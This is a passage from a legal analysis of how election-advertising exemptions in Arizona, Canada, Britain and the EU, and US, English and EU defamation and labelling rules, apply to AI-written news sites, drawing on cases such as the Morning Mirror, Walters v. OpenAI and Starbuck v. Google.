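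In May 2024, lawyers for Star Spangled Media, which ran a website called the Morning Mirror, asked Arizona's regulator to confirm that the Act didn't apply to the company. Its *Advisory Opinion Request* (2024) described a left-of-centre outlet that hired writers, covered sports and weather as well as politics, and endorsed nobody. The company said its revenue came from nonprofit grants. It wanted to publish articles about Arizona candidates and pay to promote the articles on Facebook, Google and other news sites. It argued that this was ordinary publishing, and cited the FEC's decision on Courier Newsroom.

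The regulator's staff reviewed the site when it was about three months old and found roughly nine stories on general subjects, including one about left-handed baseball pitchers, and more than 40 local items. Many of these were profiles of politicians, mainly in Michigan and Pennsylvania, apparently compiled from the candidates' own websites and aggregators such as Ballotpedia. The site had no masthead, bylines, contact details or address, and staff saw almost no original reporting.

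The Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2024-05* (2024) applied the FEC's two-step test and accepted the Mirror as a press entity. The commission also accepted the company's word that no candidate, party or political action committee owned or controlled the site. But it couldn't determine whether the political articles were comparable to the site's usual output. The FEC's lawyers could answer this question for Courier because they knew something about its reporters and daily work. The commission had no information about the Mirror's editorial process, so it couldn't tell whether the same people produced and reviewed both kinds of article. It declined to confirm the exemption but didn't rule it out. It also decided that grants with nothing given in return aren't business income, so the company's other argument for avoiding the rules failed.

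Secrecy hurt Star Spangled Media in Arizona, though it usually helps publishers in federal enforcement. Arizona's advisory opinions, like the FEC's, protect anyone who follows them in good faith. Star Spangled Media wanted that protection but couldn't get it without describing its newsroom. The operator of an AI-written site would likewise have to explain whether anyone reviews the articles, and who.

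Two months later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published evidence of close ties between the site and Forward Majority, a super PAC that supports Democrats in state legislative races. Super PACs are committees that can raise unlimited sums to spend independently of candidates. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes 90 Facebook and Instagram ads, costing $88,938, that all promoted articles about individual Democratic candidates. The ads covered 34 districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, including 29 of the 31 that Forward Majority was targeting in those states.

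The three states have 533 legislative districts, so 34 districts picked at random would include about two of the targets. That comparison is a little unfair, since anybody who wanted Democrats to win would concentrate on close races. But the researchers also found 22 draft ads on the website of an advertising agency that had worked for Forward Majority, and the names of the ads' image files began with "FwdMaj".

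The timing of the ads is the most useful evidence for applying the exemption. The researchers matched 53 draft ads to articles on the site, and the agency had posted 46 of them before the Mirror published the matching article, one of them 18 days before. A newspaper usually advertises stories it already has. The Mirror may have published some stories to give the ads something to link to, which would be a good reason to treat the promotion as campaigning.

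The researchers acknowledged that none of this disproved what the company had told the regulator about its ownership. Forward Majority and the agency didn't respond to their questions. A political action committee that secretly operated a site would lose Arizona's exemption, but one that only helped fund the site might not.

By late August the Mirror had run no ads for Arizona candidates, although Forward Majority had ten target districts there. The regulator's refusal may be the reason. The site had spent an average of just under $30,000 per state in the other three, which would have exceeded Arizona's $25,000 threshold.

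The commission classed the Mirror as a press entity partly because of nine general-interest stories. Its chairman, Mark Kimble, a former newspaper journalist, was uneasy about accepting such sites as press at all. At the meeting that approved the opinion, he asked whether publishers would be exempt for "cloaking their political views with some kind of canned news". The staff had no definitive answer.

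### The California Courier

The California Courier, which is unrelated to Courier Newsroom, has spent more than $80,000 since 2021 promoting its stories on Facebook. Many of the stories attack Democrats. One ad described Proposition 50, the redistricting measure that California voters approved in November 2025, as "a scheme critics say is meant to undermine voter-approved protections".

The Courier doesn't disclose its owner or funding. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* found apparent ties to the Lincoln Club, a group of conservative donors in Orange County. One of the site's few named writers describes himself as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, which is tied to the club, and the site promoted a documentary an hour after the foundation did. These links are suggestive but don't establish who owns or funds the site. The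 club, the foundation and the site didn't respond to questions.

It is unclear what California law required the Courier to disclose, and The Markup identifies no legal duty that the site failed to meet. The requirements would depend on whether the state treated the promoted posts as campaign spending or as publicity for a news site. The Proposition 50 ad is harder to classify than an ordinary campaign ad because it reports what "critics say" and doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

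Arizona's Act would fit that ad better, since it covers paid communications that oppose a ballot measure even if they contain no instruction on how to vote. The Courier might still have avoided the Act's duties. It spread its Facebook spending over more than four years, so it may never have spent $50,000 in a single election cycle. A donors' club also isn't on the list of disqualified owners, unless it counts as a political action committee.

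### Canada exempts kinds of text

Canada's exemption doesn't depend on who owns the publisher. The election advertising rules in the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2014) cover advertising during an election period that "promotes or opposes a registered party or the election of a candidate". The definition excludes "an editorial, a debate, a speech, an interview, a column, a letter" and "a commentary or news". Parliament amended a related definition in 2026 and kept the same list. That definition, in the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2026), also excludes personal political views that individuals post online non-commercially.

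In effect, the list exempts an article based on its format rather than on the publication it appears in. A language model can write a column as easily as an advertisement, and the Act doesn't require a column to have a human author, an editor or a history of earlier issues. Unlike the US exemptions, the list has no exception for a publication that a candidate or party owns.

The main safeguard is probably the phrase "for greater certainty", which introduces the list. Legislators normally use it to confirm what a definition already means. On that reading, Parliament was confirming that a genuine column isn't advertising, so an advertiser couldn't escape the rules by calling an advertisement a column.

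A witness at a Canadian parliamentary committee similarly doubted that a proposed exception using the same language would cover a publication whose "primary purpose is to influence" voters, but said the courts would have to decide (transcript on openparliament.ca). If the courts agreed with the witness, they would need evidence of why a site exists, which an anonymous operator is unlikely to supply.

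### Britain exempts newspapers, periodicals and broadcasts

British law limits what outside groups can spend to influence national elections. The MTA's *CBI General Election 2024 guidance around regulated activity and non-party campaigning* explains when businesses and other groups must report. A registered group must report its spending and donations if it spends more than £20,000 on regulated activity in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, during the year before a general election.

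The UK's *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* exempts "the publication of any matter relating to an election, other than an advertisement" if it appears in "a newspaper or periodical", a broadcast by the BBC or the Welsh-language channel S4C, or a programme on a licensed service. Of the four jurisdictions' exemptions, this one depends most clearly on format. A newspaper's owner, politics and staff make no difference, so a printed weekly could qualify even if a chatbot wrote all of it.

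The British list doesn't mention websites, and Parliament didn't add them when it used the same categories for the 2011 referendum, under the heading *Press comment etc not subject to spending controls*. An online-only publisher therefore has to argue that its site is a periodical. This is reasonable for a site that publishes regularly, and the FEC reads the similar US phrase to include websites. But the list is specific about broadcasters, even naming the licensing laws, so a court might conclude that Parliament would have named websites if it had wanted to include them.

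This uncertainty affects online-only newsrooms with editors and reporters as much as AI-written sites.

### The EU's payment condition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires publishers to label political advertisements and provide a notice identifying the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the amount spent. The rules took full effect in October 2025.

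Article 1(2) exempts political views and other editorial material "regardless of the medium through which they are expressed", provided they are "subject to editorial responsibility". Material in a newspaper, on a website or in an email newsletter can qualify. The exemption does not apply if a third party provides "specific payment or other remuneration" for the content or in connection with it.

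If a German newspaper's columnist endorses a candidate for the European Parliament, the columnist's salary doesn't affect the exemption, because the newspaper pays it. But if a trade association pays the newspaper €5,000 to run the column, the exemption no longer applies, even if the columnist believes every word and the editor would have run it without payment. Since the column is meant to influence an election, it then needs a label and a notice naming the association.

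The result is the same if the association pays the columnist to write the piece or pays a platform to promote it, because the condition covers every stage from preparation to dissemination. A consultation draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) also counts benefits such as travel, accommodation and free access to events as payment.

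In the three months before an election, companies generally can't provide political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU. If a company from outside the EU paid for the column during that period, labeling it wouldn't make it legal.

The word "specific" suggests that ordinary subscriptions and general donations don't count. The Morning Mirror's grants would be harder to classify. The nonprofits wanted to fund its type of coverage and to build an audience for it with targeted advertising, so a regulator could see the grants either as general support or as payment for promotion. A European Union safeguard against artificial arrangements places the transparency duties on whoever actually provides the advertising service.

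The regulation is also unclear about publishers that pay to promote their own articles, as Courier Newsroom did. Article 1(2) refers to third parties, but under one of the regulation's introductory recitals, opinions "could be considered to be political advertising" if an advertising service later promotes them. A promoted article that the FEC's lawyers regarded as ordinary publishing might therefore need a label in the EU.

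### One AI-written column under all four laws

Suppose a language model writes a column endorsing a candidate for the legislature, and a site with no named editor publishes it a month before an election. Nobody pays the site to run it. The table shows the likely result under each law, and what would change if a nonprofit then gave the site the equivalent of $50,000 to promote the column on social media.

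| Law | Unpaid column | With $50,000 of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Probably no duties, because the Act covers paid communications | Depends on whether the promotion counts as ordinary publishing for the site |
| Canada | Exempt as a column | The column may stay exempt, but the promoted posts could count as advertising |
| Britain | Press exemption uncertain, but spending is probably far below the reporting threshold | Probably has to be reported, because advertisements aren't exempt |
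| EU | No label, because nobody provided a paid advertising service | Needs a label and a notice naming the nonprofit |

The missing editor makes little difference to the unpaid column. It could matter in Arizona if the site asked for an advisory opinion, as the Morning Mirror did. In the EU, Article 1(2) applies only if somebody has editorial responsibility, but it doesn't require the publisher to name that person. If nobody had that responsibility, the labelling rules still wouldn't apply, because they cover only advertising services that people normally pay for. The EU also exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity, but that exemption would be hard to claim for an unsigned column written by software.

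In Britain, the outcome depends on how much an operator spends. Spending used to be a rough guide to how much campaigning a group was doing, because more leaflets and articles cost more money. With a language model, an operator could publish a different endorsement for every constituency and stay well below the £20,000 threshold.

The EU rule works best for the promoted version because the outcome depends on the nonprofit's payment, so nobody has to judge whether the site is real journalism. Regulators still have to discover the payment. In the Morning Mirror's case, the clues came from file names that an advertising agency had left on a public web page.

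A payment test can also miss political sites that reach readers without paid promotion, as the Kalamazoo Beacon did when ChatGPT cited it in answers. An owner who covered the small cost of running such a site wouldn't need a third party's money.

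## Defamation: the protections publishers rely on and how automation changes them

US defamation law has no general press exemption. In August 2026, an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to a college basketball player because the New York Times had wrongly reported that he was at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to The Game Nashville's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026).

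Publishers rely on several separate protections. Most cover everyone who publishes, including bloggers like Crystal Cox. A few apply to particular kinds of publication, and at least one may protect only the media. The Supreme Court requires people who sue the media over matters of public concern to prove that the story was false, but it hasn't decided whether this rule also applies to other defendants.

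Using software to write articles causes the most trouble for protections that depend on what the publisher knew or believed. A court can treat AI-written text much as it would treat a reporter's if the protection depends only on what the article says.

### Actual malice and negligence

Until 1964, a publisher in most states could be liable for a false and damaging statement even if the publisher had been careful. That year, the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over an advertisement by civil rights supporters that got some details about the local police wrong. The Court ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It later extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities and people who lead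 public campaigns. They must prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

*Sullivan* resembles an AI case in one respect, because the Times had printed words that somebody else wrote. Articles in the paper's own files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had compared them. The Court said that knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement, so the articles in the files didn't prove that the Times knew it was false. By the same reasoning, contradictory information in a language model's training data probably doesn't prove that a publisher knew the model's output was false.

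Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), publishers are reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about a statement, so carelessness isn't enough. But a jury may disbelieve publishers who swear they believed a story if someone made it up, if it was wildly improbable, or if there were obvious reasons to distrust the source.

Plaintiffs often fail the actual malice test even when everyone knows whose state of mind is at issue. Johnson (2026), in *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart*, reports that a former executive of the voting-machine company Dominion lost a suit in October against Patrick Byrne, who had financed a film about the 2020 election. The standard will probably last for now. According to a post in Techdirt's *actual malice* archive, the Supreme Court declined in mid-2026 to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that critics saw as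 an attempt to overturn *Sullivan*, although Justice Clarence Thomas again objected to the rule.

Private plaintiffs have less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely said that a Chicago lawyer was a communist and had a criminal record. The Court let states choose their own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as they required some fault. Most chose negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable publisher would. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual harm, including distress, but must usually prove actual malice to win punitive damages over a matter of public concern.

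A court can judge an automated site's negligence by what its operator did, such as whether they tested the system, kept it away from crime stories, or had someone check accusations against named people. Actual malice requires a person who knew the statement was false or doubted its truth, and an automatically generated story may involve no such person.

### Repeating what other people said

Someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first said it, so adding "police say" to an accusation doesn't by itself protect a newspaper. Several defences limit this rule.

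The **fair report privilege** protects a fair and accurate account of an official document or proceeding. In many states, the publisher must also make clear that the accusation comes from the official source. In its modern form, the privilege doesn't depend on whether the publisher believes the accusation, so an operator whose program correctly summarises an indictment can have the same protection as a newspaper with a court reporter. Some statutes are narrower. One in Texas refers to publication by "a newspaper or other periodical", so the format of the publication also matters.

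The privilege then depends on accuracy, and a summary can be wrong in ways that look minor. The businessman Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X in 2026 over AI answers about the US securities regulator's case against him. A federal court had found that he sold securities without registering them, but it left the fraud allegations undecided, and he settled without admitting them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the AI answers stated that a federal court had ruled that he committed fraud. A newspaper would have the privilege if it wrote that the regulator alleged fraud, but not if it wrote that a court found fraud.

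**Neutral reportage** comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). The New York Times had reported the society's accusation that certain scientists were paid to lie about pesticides. A federal appeals court protected the article, regardless of the reporter's own doubts, because a responsible, prominent organisation had made serious charges against public figures and the Times had reported them accurately and without taking sides.

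A program may have no private views, but that doesn't make a site's reporting disinterested under the neutral reportage defence, because the operator chooses what the program looks for. A site that instructs it to collect accusations against one Senate candidate isn't disinterested. If the software invents the accusation, the publisher also can't show that a responsible organisation made it. Few publishers could count on the defence in any case. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in 2004, and the Delaware judge in Dominion's suit against Fox News refused to apply it in 2023.

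The **wire service defence** protects outlets that republish stories from a news agency. Florida's highest court accepted it in 1933 because a small newspaper can't re-report every Associated Press story, and other states followed. The defence applies only if the agency is reputable, the newspaper prints the story without substantial change, and the newspaper doesn't know the story is false and nothing in the text warns that it might be.

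Unlike a language model, a news agency has reporters, issues corrections and has a reputation to lose over a particular story, which weakens an operator's claim that the model is its wire service. An operator who has a model rewrite a genuine agency story faces a different problem, because the rewrite may be a substantial change and any new error is the operator's own. The traditional practice of reprinting the original is safer.

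### Opinions, corrections and other people's content

*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned a sports column suggesting that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl. The Supreme Court rejected a blanket exemption for opinion and asked whether the column stated or implied something that could be proved false. Columnists can still reach harsh and unfair conclusions if they set out the true facts behind them, because readers can judge for themselves. They can lose that protection if the facts are wrong. The protection for an AI-generated column therefore also depends on its facts being true, and a model can invent facts while imitating the confident tone of an opinion page.

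Retraction statutes reduce what a plaintiff can recover from a publisher. California's Civil Code section 48a covers print or electronic publications that contain news on matters of public concern and appear at least weekly. A plaintiff who wants more than provable financial losses must demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the article. If the publisher runs a sufficiently prominent correction within three weeks, the plaintiff can recover only those losses.

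An older version of the statute protected "newspapers", and in 1983 a California appeals court ruled in the entertainer Carol Burnett's suit against the National Enquirer that the Enquirer was not one. The court thought the legislature wanted to protect publications that handle news too quickly to check everything, while the Enquirer had weeks to prepare its stories. Under the current wording, a content farm can qualify by publishing every week. It can also publish minutes after an event, although it doesn't have to. The plaintiff is supposed to serve the demand at the place of publication, which may be impossible if a site gives no address.

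Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service or its user as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a reader posts a libel under a newspaper's article, the reader is liable but the newspaper usually isn't. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, discusses why this doesn't protect AI-generated content. An AI company that produces a false sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it, and the statute treats anyone who is partly responsible as a content provider.

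A news site could argue that the AI company wrote the article and the site only passed it on. That argument might work if the site copied a chatbot answer that someone else had generated, but it is much less convincing if the site's owner designed the prompts, chose the subject and ordered the article. Section 230 would probably still protect a separate service that merely carried the finished article.

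### What courts have decided about AI developers

Nearly all the known AI defamation cases are against the companies that make AI systems, and some of the reasoning in those cases doesn't apply to news publishers.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first major US ruling on AI defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a court complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it.

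Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, since he knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and it had shown him repeated warnings. On negligence, she noted that Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She also found no actual malice and thought OpenAI's warnings ruled out "any possibility" that a jury could find it (quoted in *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*).

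In a brief reported by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison has some force, since a disclaimer doesn't make a rumour harmless. But the only person who received the statement about Walters checked and rejected it. Goldman considers the case so weak that it offers others only limited lessons.

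Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes Google's AI output, which described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit". The Volokh Conspiracy describes its provable financial losses as an important advantage over earlier plaintiffs. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had asked too late and sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

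The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued two AI developers. His suit against Meta, filed in Delaware in April 2025, sought more than $5 million because Meta's AI had generated text claiming he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. According to Fortune, Starbuck said he was in Tennessee that day. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on whether the company was at fault.

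Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further. Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24. The suit lists 22 statements, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Starbuck had complained publicly about Google's AI since December 2023 and had written to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements date from August 14, 2025, or later. Adams reasoned that if the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, Google might have known about them and done nothing.

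More unusually, Starbuck alleges that the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the word of an AI he called a habitual liar. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses the alleged admission as a theory of actual malice. Adams called the allegation sensational but let it proceed because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, before either side has to produce evidence. The ruling is therefore not a prediction that Starbuck will win. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

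Starbuck's early victory shows how much notice can matter. Another plaintiff, the former FBI operative James Keene, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, kept including false claims about Keene long after Google had heard about them, including that Keene was serving a life sentence for murder. Part of the case survived Google's motion to dismiss in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

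The German court that held Google liable in June likewise had evidence that an AI answer remained similar after a formal warning. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court treated the summary as an independent answer because it organised material in a way that no single source did. Connor reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links. Google said it would appeal.

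### Publishers of AI-written articles

An article in the Dallas Bar Association (2026) newsletter noted that the few US suits so far had targeted AI companies, but that suits over republished AI output would fit traditional defamation law more naturally. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) predicts that a plaintiff would have better odds against a newspaper that prints a chatbot's falsehood than against the chatbot's maker. That seems right, because OpenAI could point to warnings that one sceptical user had read, while a news site presents its articles to everybody as news. A site might gain a legal argument by telling readers not to believe its stories, but it would also give them less reason to visit.

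The clearest early case against a publisher comes from Ireland. On October 11, 2023, a Hong Kong news company, BNN, published an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". Microsoft's news service, MSN, carried it with a photograph of the broadcaster Dave Fanning, who had nothing to do with the trial. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft, and in January 2024 his lawyers asked Ireland's High Court for permission to serve the papers on BNN abroad, according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ’s Dave Fanning initiates defamation case* (2024). The court does not appear to have ruled on who was at fault.

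RTÉ reports that the article had a human byline and disappeared the next day. According to The Journal, Fanning's solicitors believed that an AI program for aggregating stories might have malfunctioned and added the photograph. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect Microsoft if BNN had supplied the photograph with the article, but probably not if Microsoft's own software had put an innocent man's picture next to the headline.

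Hoodline, a US network of local news sites, reported on its San Jose site that the district attorney of San Mateo County had been charged with murder. The software had misread a press release about a case that the district attorney's office was prosecuting, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 825*. The passage quoted in Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* gives the prosecutor's title to the accused man. Anyone who knew the county would have noticed the error, but a district attorney who sued would still have to prove actual malice, as a public official.

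US publishers of AI-written articles have so far faced more visible trouble over copying than over defamation. In November 2026, a nonprofit newsroom in the Chicago suburbs filed a copyright suit against the AI publisher Surround Sound for republishing its reporting and photographs (Culpepper, 2026, *A nonprofit news outlet in Chicago’s suburbs sues an AI competitor*). *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) describes a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests AI-generated content. But no US court seems to have decided whether a publisher acted with actual malice by running an AI article that nobody had read.

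### If nobody read it, whose state of mind counts?

A literal reading of *Sullivan* suggests that an official who sues over an article that nobody at the publisher has read must lose. The rule requires that a responsible person knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and people can't doubt a sentence they have never seen. The Volokh Conspiracy applied similar reasoning to *Walters*, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the false statements unless Walters had told the company. The rule is also meant to protect publishers who make honest mistakes, and courts have never required them to investigate every claim.

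This answer gives operators a reason not to review articles. An editor who reads a draft, feels uneasy and publishes it anyway can lose the case, while an operator who switches off the review step is safe. The Supreme Court resisted something similar in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), where a newspaper had chosen not to listen to a tape that could have confirmed or disproved its story. The Court let a jury treat this as deliberately avoiding the truth. But the newspaper already had reasons to doubt that particular story. *Harte-Hanks* doesn't clearly cover an operator who avoids the truth in general by never looking at any article.

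Companies that run autonomously could make the problem worse. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure for such companies two weeks before the Starbuck ruling. If one of them published news, there might be no responsible person to whom a plaintiff could attribute the knowledge.

A court could instead look at the operator's decision to run the system. Under *St. Amant*, publishers risk a finding of recklessness when they rely on a source they have obvious reasons to distrust. An operator who knows that a model invents quotations and crimes, and publishes its output unread, is relying on such a source. Few jurors would sympathize with a newspaper that printed everything filed by a reporter with the same record.

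But knowing that some articles will be wrong is different from thinking that a particular one probably is. Suppose 41 in 100 of a site's AI-written articles contain one invented claim, roughly the rate the US newspaper audit found, and each article makes 20 factual claims. Then only about 2% of the claims are invented, and the operator has no particular reason to doubt any one of them. Similarly, Cason held in *Walters* that publishers aren't negligent simply because they know they can make mistakes, as every newspaper does.

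The recklessness argument is stronger when the operator knows more specifically what the system gets wrong. An operator who has seen it confuse prosecutors with defendants, and still uses it to write about arrests, has reason to doubt its next article about an arrest. In *Starbuck*, Adams listed invented stories, inherent improbability and a refusal to acknowledge known errors as possible evidence of malice. She also declined to rule out that Google's legal department was among the responsible people, since creating and managing an AI tool is a team effort. At a site with one operator, the responsible person would be easy to identify.

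Notice of a falsehood helps a plaintiff less against a news site than against a chatbot. A chatbot publishes its answer afresh for each user, so a complaint about one answer can come before the chatbot repeats the falsehood to someone else. US courts generally treat an online article as published once, when it first appears, and a complaint usually arrives after that. Adams noted that some courts have inferred malice from a refusal to retract, but in *Sullivan* the Times's failure to retract wasn't enough. A complaint would help most if the system later wrote a new article with the same false claim.

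Under a negligence standard borrowed from product liability, courts would not have to determine anyone's state of mind. Manufacturers can be liable for selling a product without reasonable safeguards, whatever they believed about the item that caused the injury. A court could similarly ask whether a reasonable operator would have compared names with the source document or held back accusations of crime until a person had read them. This standard suits the way AI errors arise and gives operators a reason to add checks instead of removing them.

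However, someone has to define what the standard requires, and the claim in *Walters* failed partly because nobody did. If courts base the standard on common practice, an industry that rarely checks anything could set itself a low one. Lawsuits over system design would also be expensive for small newsrooms, even those that win. The largest obstacle is constitutional. *Gertz* allows negligence claims by private people, but *Sullivan* doesn't allow them by officials or candidates, and a state legislature can't change that. Most of the people named in election coverage would therefore still have to prove that the operator was reckless.

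For now, an operator who reads none of the system's articles before publication probably has a good defence if a politician sues, unless the operator knew the system had already made similar errors. The same operator faces much more risk from a private person with provable losses, such as a contractor whose customers have cancelled.

### A misreported court filing

A lawsuit accuses a building company of overcharging a school district, and the complaint says that Maria Ortiz discovered the overcharging. An AI-written article says that the complaint accuses Ortiz of helping to arrange it, and nobody reads the article before it is published.

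The fair report privilege doesn't apply, because the error reverses Ortiz's role in the case. The wire service defence fails because no reputable agency supplied the story. Section 230 probably doesn't help the site, because it used its own system to generate the text. Ortiz's claim therefore depends on fault, and the standard of fault depends on whether Ortiz is a public official or public figure.

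| What the operator did | Ortiz is a candidate for the school board | Ortiz is the district's bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing, and knew of no similar errors | Ortiz probably loses | Ortiz can win if a reasonable publisher would have checked |
| Read nothing, but knew the system had confused witnesses with wrongdoers before | Ortiz has a real chance of proving recklessness | Ortiz has a strong negligence claim and might win punitive damages |
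| Read the article but not the complaint, and believed it | Ortiz probably loses | Ortiz can win if a reasonable publisher would have read the complaint |

The editor in the last row reviewed the article, but the candidate is no better off, because a fluent draft gives an editor few reasons to doubt it, and an editor who honestly believes an article is true does not publish it with actual malice. The editor would have found the mistake only by comparing the article with the complaint, and reading the complaint is a large part of the work the software was meant to save.

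### A column that rests on an invented vote

A model writes a column about a city council member named Lee: "Lee voted to sell Riverside Park to a donor's company. That is corruption, and voters should end it." Lee never cast such a vote.

If the vote were real, the column would probably be safe, because readers would know what Lee had done and could decide whether "corruption" was too strong a word. But the software invented the vote, so the column contains a factual claim that Lee can prove false with the council's minutes. Under *Milkovich*, labeling the piece a column doesn't protect that claim. Deleting the sentence about the vote might not fix this, since a bare accusation of corruption can imply that the writer knows facts that justify it.

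Lee is a public official, so the case depends on whether Lee can prove actual malice. If a human columnist had made up the vote, Lee would have nearly ideal evidence, because people who invent a fact know that it is false. When a model invents the vote, the falsehood and the harm to Lee are the same, but no person knew that the statement was false, so Lee must rely on what the operator knew about the system.

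If a member of Congress had drafted the column with a chatbot and sent it to a newspaper, Lee could sue both the member and the newspaper. The court would consider the member's state of mind and the editor's separately. The editor might have honestly trusted the member, who might have honestly trusted the chatbot.

### The English public interest defence

In England, if nobody read an article before publication, that mainly disadvantages the publisher, because claimants don't have to prove fault. They must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and the publisher then needs a defence.

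Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 provides a defence for statements on matters of public interest. The defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. The defence can succeed even if the statement is false. In deciding whether the belief was reasonable, the court must make "such allowance for editorial judgement as it considers appropriate". Judges therefore give newsrooms some leeway in deciding how to present a story and how much checking it needed before publication.

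That allowance is hard to claim if nobody exercised any judgement. The Act refers to belief about publishing "the statement complained of", so an operator's belief that reports on council meetings are generally in the public interest may not cover every article the system writes. Even if a court accepted a belief about a whole category of articles, the operator would have to explain why it was reasonable to publish accusations against named people without a check.

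Section 4 also has a rule similar to neutral reportage. If an article gives an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court ignores any failure to verify the accusations. The publisher must still show the required belief. An editor who had compared the AI draft about Ortiz with the complaint would probably have caught the mistake. If the editor had missed a subtler one, they could at least have told the court how they had checked the draft and why the story seemed worth publishing.

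## The EU rule that exempts AI text under editorial responsibility

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires publishers to label text that AI has generated or manipulated if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They can leave off the label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has gone through human review or editorial control. The only other exception is for fighting crime.

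The EU exemption depends almost entirely on whether someone is accountable for the text. Unlike the US federal election exemption, it is open to sites that political parties own. Its benefit is modest, because an operator who does not qualify can still publish everything with a label.

The Act doesn't define human review, editorial control or editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on July 20, set out how the Commission understands these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

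### Which texts need a label

The duty to label falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes. At a newspaper, the deployer is the company, not the reporter or freelancer who typed the prompt. A platform or hosting service that only carries other people's text is not a deployer.

The rule is harder to apply to text from outside suppliers. According to the Commission, a company isn't a deployer if it commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. A news site that buys finished articles on the same terms could argue that it isn't a deployer either, which would leave its supplier with the duty to label them. A newspaper that runs a politician's guest column without knowing that a chatbot drafted it may be in a similar position. The Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such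 as contract terms with distributors, to make sure that labels reach readers, but those steps don't help if the supplier never added a label.

A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. A newsletter with thousands of subscribers qualifies, but a post on a company's internal network, a message in a small private group, or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't. If a European had asked ChatGPT about the Michigan race and got an answer citing the Kalamazoo Beacon, Article 50(4) would not have required a label on the answer. Other parts of Article 50 require AI developers to make clear that people are dealing with AI and to mark its output in a form that software can read. A service that sent each subscriber a differently worded version of the same story would be a borderline case, and the Commission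 gives no example like it.

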